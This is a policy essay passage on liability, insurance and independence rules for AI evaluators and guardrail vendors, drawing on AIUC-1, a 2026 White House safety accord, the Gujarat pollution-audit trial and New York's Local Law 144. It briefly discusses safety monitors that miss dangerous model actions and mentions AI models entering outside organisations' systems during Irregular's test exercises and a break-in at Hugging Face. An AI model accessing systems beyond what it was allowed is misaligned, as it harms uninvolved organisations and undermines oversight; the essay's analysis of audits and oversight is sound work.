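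Langenbucher opposes strict liability for organisations that check compliance with AI laws. The meaning of terms such as "fairness" remains disputed, so an evaluator cannot know in advance what a court will treat as a mistake. New evaluators also have no reputation to lose and may attract clients by being lenient. Although strict liability might curb that leniency, she expects evaluators to respond with excessive and inefficient checks. Her objection is weaker when the evaluator certifies a number, such as a 98% catch rate on a specified set of conversations, because that is easier to verify than fairness.

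*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) treats gatekeeper liability as a supplement to the liability of the individuals and companies directly responsible, so supporters of any such rule have to show that it improves on direct liability. For a guardrail, a legislator should first consider what the vendor and deployer can pay. The case for also holding the evaluator liable is strongest when the maker may be insolvent by the time people discover the harm, as PIP was.

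### Policies that exclude AI and policies that cover it

Insurance can provide money that a small vendor does not have, but ordinary business policies may not cover AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The broadest version excludes bodily injury. It defines generative AI by its ability to create content, so it might not apply to a guardrail that only returns a verdict. It would still apply to the assistant, and an insurer could argue that a patient's injury arose from the conversation as a whole. A deployer with this exclusion could therefore lose its cover even if the guardrail was at fault.

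Insurers also sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured vendors' promises about how well their AI will perform. Such cover would suit a guardrail warranty, because testing could reveal a broken promise before anyone was injured. AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* describes cover for AI agents that speak with customers. ElevenLabs, which makes the agents, bases eligibility on safeguards that include test attacks before release and live moderation. A deployer buying such a policy should check whether it still pays if one of those safeguards fails, since that may be when the deployer needs it.

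Compulsory insurance may not protect the people who are harmed. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have insurance, but Langenbucher notes that it does not make clear whether that insurance must cover injured third parties, and thinks the requirement more likely concerns claims by the manufacturer. A patient could then have a claim that the certifier's insurance does not cover.

### What an insurer can see

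Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them if insurers cannot. Suppose the telehealth vendor is strictly liable and fully insured, and its expected claims from this customer are €500,000 a year at a 95% catch rate and €200,000 at 98%. An insurer that could see the improvement might cut the premium by €300,000, so the vendor would have reason to spend €200,000 on the better guardrail. If the insurer charged the same premium for both guardrails, the vendor would save nothing by improving.

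For full cover, the vendor's yearly fee would have to rise from €60,000 to about €460,000 to pay for the improvement and the lower premium, before the insurer's own costs and profit. The telehealth company would still gain if those extras came to less than €100,000, because it would no longer face €500,000 in expected injury costs. But it would have to recognise that the guardrail with the lower fee costs more once expected injuries are counted.

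An insurer is better placed than a buyer to judge the guardrail because it can demand access as a condition of cover and compare claims from many customers. One telehealth company should expect about 0.7 injuries a year with a guardrail that catches 98% of emergencies and 1.7 with one that catches 95%. By chance, it could easily have two injuries in a year with the better product or none with the worse one. Across 20 similar customers, the expected numbers are about 13 and 33. That gap is more than five standard deviations, so an insurer that received all the claims could detect the faulty guardrail without reading any conversations.

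This works only if patients connect their injuries to missed emergencies and their claims reach the same insurer. Claims can also take years to arrive, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model several times. An insurer of AI tools therefore also needs to test them.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer that sets the standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, combines testing with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security and other risks from AI agents. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that co-founder Rajiv Dattani was previously chief operating officer of METR. Another co-founder, Rune Kvist, compared AIUC's certificate to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which can lower a driver's insurance premium. In Fortune (2025), Kvist argued that cheaper cover would push AI vendors toward better practices faster.

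An AIUC-1 auditor gets much more access to a product than a guardrail buyer does under ordinary terms. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited for these audits, says the auditor must review the product's working code, configuration and logs. The agent must then undergo testing with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. Fieldguide (2026), whose audit software is certified, says testing continues at least quarterly. Both companies have a commercial interest in praising the standard.

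Quarterly tests could still miss a short-lived fault. If an unannounced update lowered the telehealth guardrail's catch rate to 95% just after a test, about 15 extra emergencies could go unnoticed before the next test. Adversarial prompts are also a poor test of how the guardrail handles patients who do not realise they are in danger, so an insurer could learn its miss rate from the audit only if the scenarios included such patients.

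In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, introduced a joint offering, which *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Testing the agent itself would cover something SOC 2 normally leaves out, but an auditor could still sign a report without doing the tests, as auditors allegedly did for Delve's clients.

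In a description published by KPMG, which has an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its AI products, AIUC says it provides certification, auditing and insurance. Critics including the security researcher Zack Korman argue that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest. A strict standard reduces claims, but it also reduces the number of companies that can get certified and buy cover. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own company, which gives them a reason to be strict that rating agencies lacked.

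The strength of that reply depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, says that AIUC does not carry the full risk itself. According to the article, AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer, and part of that commission depends on results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC received 15% of each premium and another 5% if claims stayed low. Certifying a doubtful agent with a €100,000 premium would earn AIUC €15,000 even if the agent caused a €1 million loss, which the partner insurer would pay. If the bonus depended on total claims across all AIUC's policies, and these brought in €5 million in premiums, the same loss could cost AIUC its €250,000 bonus. AIUC would then have a strong reason to refuse the certificate. A deployer that wants to know how much the certificate is worth should therefore ask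 how the commission works and whether the insurer that pays the claims has checked the standard itself.

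## Setting qualifications and independence rules for AI evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page list of voluntary safety commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The signatories agreed to let outside auditors check their safety controls, but the accord has no rules about who those auditors should be.

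### Promises and deadlines

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of checks. A company sets up controls to monitor its most advanced models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

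The White House met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December and then announced deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

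Under this timetable, an auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit against. If the company asks the auditor to help write them, the auditor will later judge its own work.

The auditor's task is also unclear. The accord calls for someone to assess whether the controls work, but the December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor assessing the controls could truthfully report that every monitor was running as designed, even if the design missed one dangerous action in 20. Someone hired to monitor the models would have to look for the missed actions.

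Under the accord, if the auditor finds a serious weakness, the company should fix it under the board committee's supervision. The company decides how quickly to fix it, and whether to delay a release or tell its customers.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, though he is also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that lied about passing an audit could still face action for deceiving the public, as TRUSTe did over the yearly checks it skipped. It would be much harder to prove that a company had lied about an auditor's independence, because the accord does not define independence.

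The accord also does not help most buyers of oversight tools. It applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, not to small guardrail vendors like the one in the telehealth example. Amazon, which sells Bedrock Guardrails, did not sign.

### Criticism from people who sell audits

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main gap is its failure to say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise with a thorough audit and another with a superficial one. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The problem is worse if the evaluator also helped to design the controls.

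Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work. Desai also thinks neither profession competing for this work is fully qualified. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while accountants and similar assessors know how to test a company's controls and weigh evidence.

Schellman, the company Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) openly acknowledges a similar interest, arguing that a credible audit market would protect the public and keep careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

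These interests matter more for some proposals than for others. Requiring assessors to disclose what they left out would burden Schellman as much as its competitors, but allowing only accredited firms to do the work would keep competitors out, including non-profits and university groups that may understand the models better. However, Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate" and warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers.

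In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that does not depend on selling audits, is wary of third-party assessment as a whole. Legislators and companies have proposed audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. The article warns that a poorly built system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

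### Ties to developers and governments

Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that make them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics have also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about dangerous AI.

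Much of this criticism concerns METR, which investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. METR says it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to the work.

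METR's reply deals with payment better than with personal ties. Accountants usually handle a family connection by disclosing it and assigning someone else, which an evaluator can do only if it has other staff with the same skills. A belief that AI is dangerous, by contrast, could make an evaluator too harsh, but it gives the evaluator no reason to pass an unsafe model, which is the mistake most likely to hurt outsiders.

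The rules for accountants would be hard for a commercial AI evaluator to meet. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when an auditor gets more than 15% of its fees from one large public client for two years in a row, and normally requires the auditor to leave after five. An evaluator that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its fees from each one, which is over the 15% threshold.

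A government evaluator doesn't need customers, but it still answers to political superiors. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raises a concern about independence, though the report doesn't establish that any test result changed. A White House that has promised to let AI companies police themselves might not welcome a damaging result, and a future one might want a damaging result about a company it disliked.

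Developers' control over access also limits evaluators' independence. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight. An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer still needs that developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and a developer that disliked one report could give less access next time.

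### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed technical qualifications, and each could audit only a limited number of factories. But every factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 factories, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

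- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured some of the same chimneys and drains again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust), while independent measurements found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

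Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those under the old one, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

The old system shows that qualifications do not make auditors honest when the audited company chooses and pays them. The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the factories in the new system got all the changes at once. The changes probably reinforced each other. Suppose an AI evaluator would lose a €50,000 client by reporting a bad result, and a public body rechecks one evaluation in five. If a recheck always exposes a false report, the penalty has to exceed €250,000 to make lying unprofitable. If the public body assigns the evaluator's clients at random, a lenient report wins no extra work,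 so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

A regulator could also look for the clustering that appeared in Gujarat. Suppose guardrails need a 98% catch rate to pass, and an evaluator tests 20 of them on 1,000 invented emergencies each. If every guardrail really catches 98%, many will score below the pass mark by chance, and each has only about a 56% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.56^20, or about one in 100,000. An evaluator that reported 20 scores just above 98% would therefore need to explain them.

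Other parts of the Gujarat trial will be harder to copy. Two technicians measuring smoke from the same chimney can expect similar numbers, but AI evaluators have few agreed measurements. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A recheck must therefore use the same version of the model, which the developer may already have replaced. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. If only three organisations can evaluate an advanced model, random assignment does little to reduce the developer's influence over them, and a mistake by one can affect several developers, as Irregular's did.

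The Gujarat regulator could also punish factories that polluted too much, and had closed some. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board. Paying auditors from a central fund could make their reports more truthful without making the models safer, unless someone outside the company can act on those reports.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

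New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the law, employers may use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that the software will be used.

The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and divides it by the share in the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence.

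The city did define independence. An auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor may still accept a fee for the audit.

Very few employers appear to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. An employer that decides its recruiters give more weight to interviews has nothing to publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites the law as an example of an audit requirement that was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour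 much.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years, and three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. Few applicants would have known to complain, since they usually cannot see how the software rejected them.

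These problems also occur outside New York. A 2026 review of audits of AI systems found few external auditors and few shared standards.

New York's law shows that a rule about auditors' independence achieves little if the audited companies can decide that the law does not apply to them. A similar law for guardrails should therefore define which companies it covers by facts a regulator can check, such as whether a company's software determines which conversations a person sees. The regulator could then pick companies at random and ask for their audit reports without waiting for a patient to complain.

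### Five ways to regulate evaluators

The main proposals address different weaknesses, and a legislator could combine most of them.

| Design | What it would mean for a guardrail's evaluator | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An outside body checks its staff, methods and independence before it can certify anything | The vendor still chooses and pays it |
| Public inspection | Inspectors reopen some of its finished evaluations | The inspectors need AI expertise and protection from political pressure |
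| Payment from a pool | A public body assigns it to vendors and pays a fixed fee | A bad evaluator gets as much work as a good one unless someone checks |
| Disclosure of scope | Its report must state the version, the test cases, the exclusions and who paid | Readers have to understand the report and act on it |
| Licensed verifiers | The state licenses it, and its approval gives the vendor legal protection | Vendors will look for the most lenient licence holder |

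Accreditation for AI auditors has already begun. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. But the certificates they issue, like a SOC 2 report, cover a company's procedures, not the accuracy of its product. Accreditation checks the evaluator more thoroughly than it checks any one evaluation. For example, TÜV Rheinland was an authorised notified body throughout the years when PIP filled its breast implants with industrial silicone.

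Public inspectors check auditors' work directly. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Some foreign governments did not let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors who could face an inspection reported serious weaknesses at their clients more often than auditors in the countries that refused. The threat of inspection therefore seems to have improved audits, although those countries may have differed in other ways.

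Inspectors can be compromised too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, helped by people who had moved from the board to the firm or hoped to. The KPMG staff then reviewed and corrected some of the audit files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI evaluators and developers also hire each other's staff, and secret test cases would be as valuable to a guardrail vendor as the inspection lists were to KPMG. A public body could write new test cases for every recheck and restrict where its staff work immediately after leaving.

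Payment from a pool has the best evidence behind it, but the industries it would affect have strong reasons to resist. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a public board choose the agency that first rated each new structured security. Issuers would still have paid for ratings but could not have shopped for a generous one. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the proposal with a study, and the SEC never introduced the system.

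A disclosure rule is the least burdensome option. If an evaluator had to state that it tested version 4.1 of a guardrail on 1,000 short English messages written by the vendor, the telehealth company would know that the 98% figure might not apply to its patients. The rule would not help the patients, because they never see the report.

### When approval protects the developer

Some proposals offer developers legal protection in return for outside verification. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have used this certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, includes a subtitle on transparency,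 independent verification and whistleblower protections.

Supporters of private verification think specialist organisations can update their standards faster than a legislature can. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require developers to buy a licensed regulator's services. Competition would encourage the regulators to find cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those that missed its targets.

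If approval brings legal protection, the developer is paying for that protection as well as for an evaluation. The excess misses in the telehealth vendor's guardrail cause about €6 million of injuries a year across its 20 customers. Approval that blocked the patients' claims could save the vendor everything it would otherwise owe them, even if the guardrail still caught only 95% of emergencies. The approval would be a "regulatory license" in Partnoy's sense, because it would be valuable whether or not it was accurate. The patients' claims would also no longer give the vendor a reason to improve the tool.

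Weaker protection would avoid some of these problems. A court could presume that an approved vendor had been careful, but let the patient prove otherwise with the vendor's own test results. The vendor could also lose the protection if it had hidden known faults from the verifier or changed the guardrail after approval. In the EU, neither the stronger nor the weaker protection could restrict patients' claims under the Product Liability Directive.

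### Whether evaluators should be protected from lawsuits

Evaluators have a strong case for protection from the companies whose systems they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI developers' terms of service often prohibit the kinds of testing that reveal dangerous behaviour. Researchers who break the terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

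An evaluator that tests guardrails through an ordinary customer account also risks a lawsuit. A vendor that bans reverse-engineering, as AWS does, could argue that sending thousands of test messages to map a filter's weaknesses violates the ban. If the threat of a lawsuit stops the evaluator from publishing a bad result, all of the vendor's customers lose that information.

Criminal law can also deter testing. Making an image of child sexual abuse is illegal even for someone checking whether an AI model can produce one. In November 2025, the UK government proposed to let authorised testers run this check under set conditions. The protection would cover only a named group doing a particular task, so careless people would have little chance of using it to avoid liability.

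Protection from liability to outsiders harmed by a test is much harder to justify. The organisations whose systems AI models entered during Irregular's exercises had not agreed to take part. If the evaluator and the developer did not have to compensate such victims, they would save money by doing fewer checks on the test environment, and outsiders would bear the risk.

The most difficult claims come from people harmed because an evaluator carelessly approved a bad product. Suppose an evaluator charges €50,000 to test the telehealth guardrail and makes a serious mistake in one of every 20 evaluations. When it does, the guardrail's customers rely on the wrong result for a year, leading to injuries costing €6 million.

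| Evaluator's share of the loss | Cost of one mistake | Average cost per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | €6 million | €300,000 |
| 10% | €600,000 | €30,000 |
| Nothing | €0 | €0 |

An evaluator that had to pay for all the losses caused by its mistakes would need to charge about seven times its present fee, and a single mistake could bankrupt it. Many evaluators would refuse the work, as the rating agencies refused expert liability in 2010. If the evaluator paid 10% of the losses, its fee would rise from €50,000 to €80,000, which a vendor with €1.2 million in yearly income could probably afford. The evaluator would also have a reason to spend up to €15,000 more on each evaluation if that halved its mistakes. If it were completely protected from liability, it would have no such reason unless it feared for its reputation or its licence.

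Evaluators warn that liability would prevent some AI evaluations, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how many. The American Association of Blood Banks had to pay damages over a patient's HIV infection, and it still accredits blood banks, now under a new name. Its survival suggests that an organisation can pay damages for some mistakes and stay in business, though one case does not prove that smaller evaluators could.

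A reasonable compromise would protect evaluators from lawsuits by the companies they test and limit what they owe for honest mistakes, perhaps to a multiple of their fee. Evaluators would get no protection if they reported tests they had not run or ignored clear evidence that a product was dangerous. The limit should apply only if the evaluator keeps its test records, because without them a claimant could not tell an honest mistake from an invented result.

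A legislature that protects both evaluators and approved developers from liability has to consider how the patient would be compensated. If the guardrail vendor could use the evaluator's approval as a defense, and the evaluator could not be sued for giving it, the patient could seek compensation only from the telehealth company. That company had no control over the detector and may have chosen it because of the approval. If it could not pay, the patient would receive no compensation.
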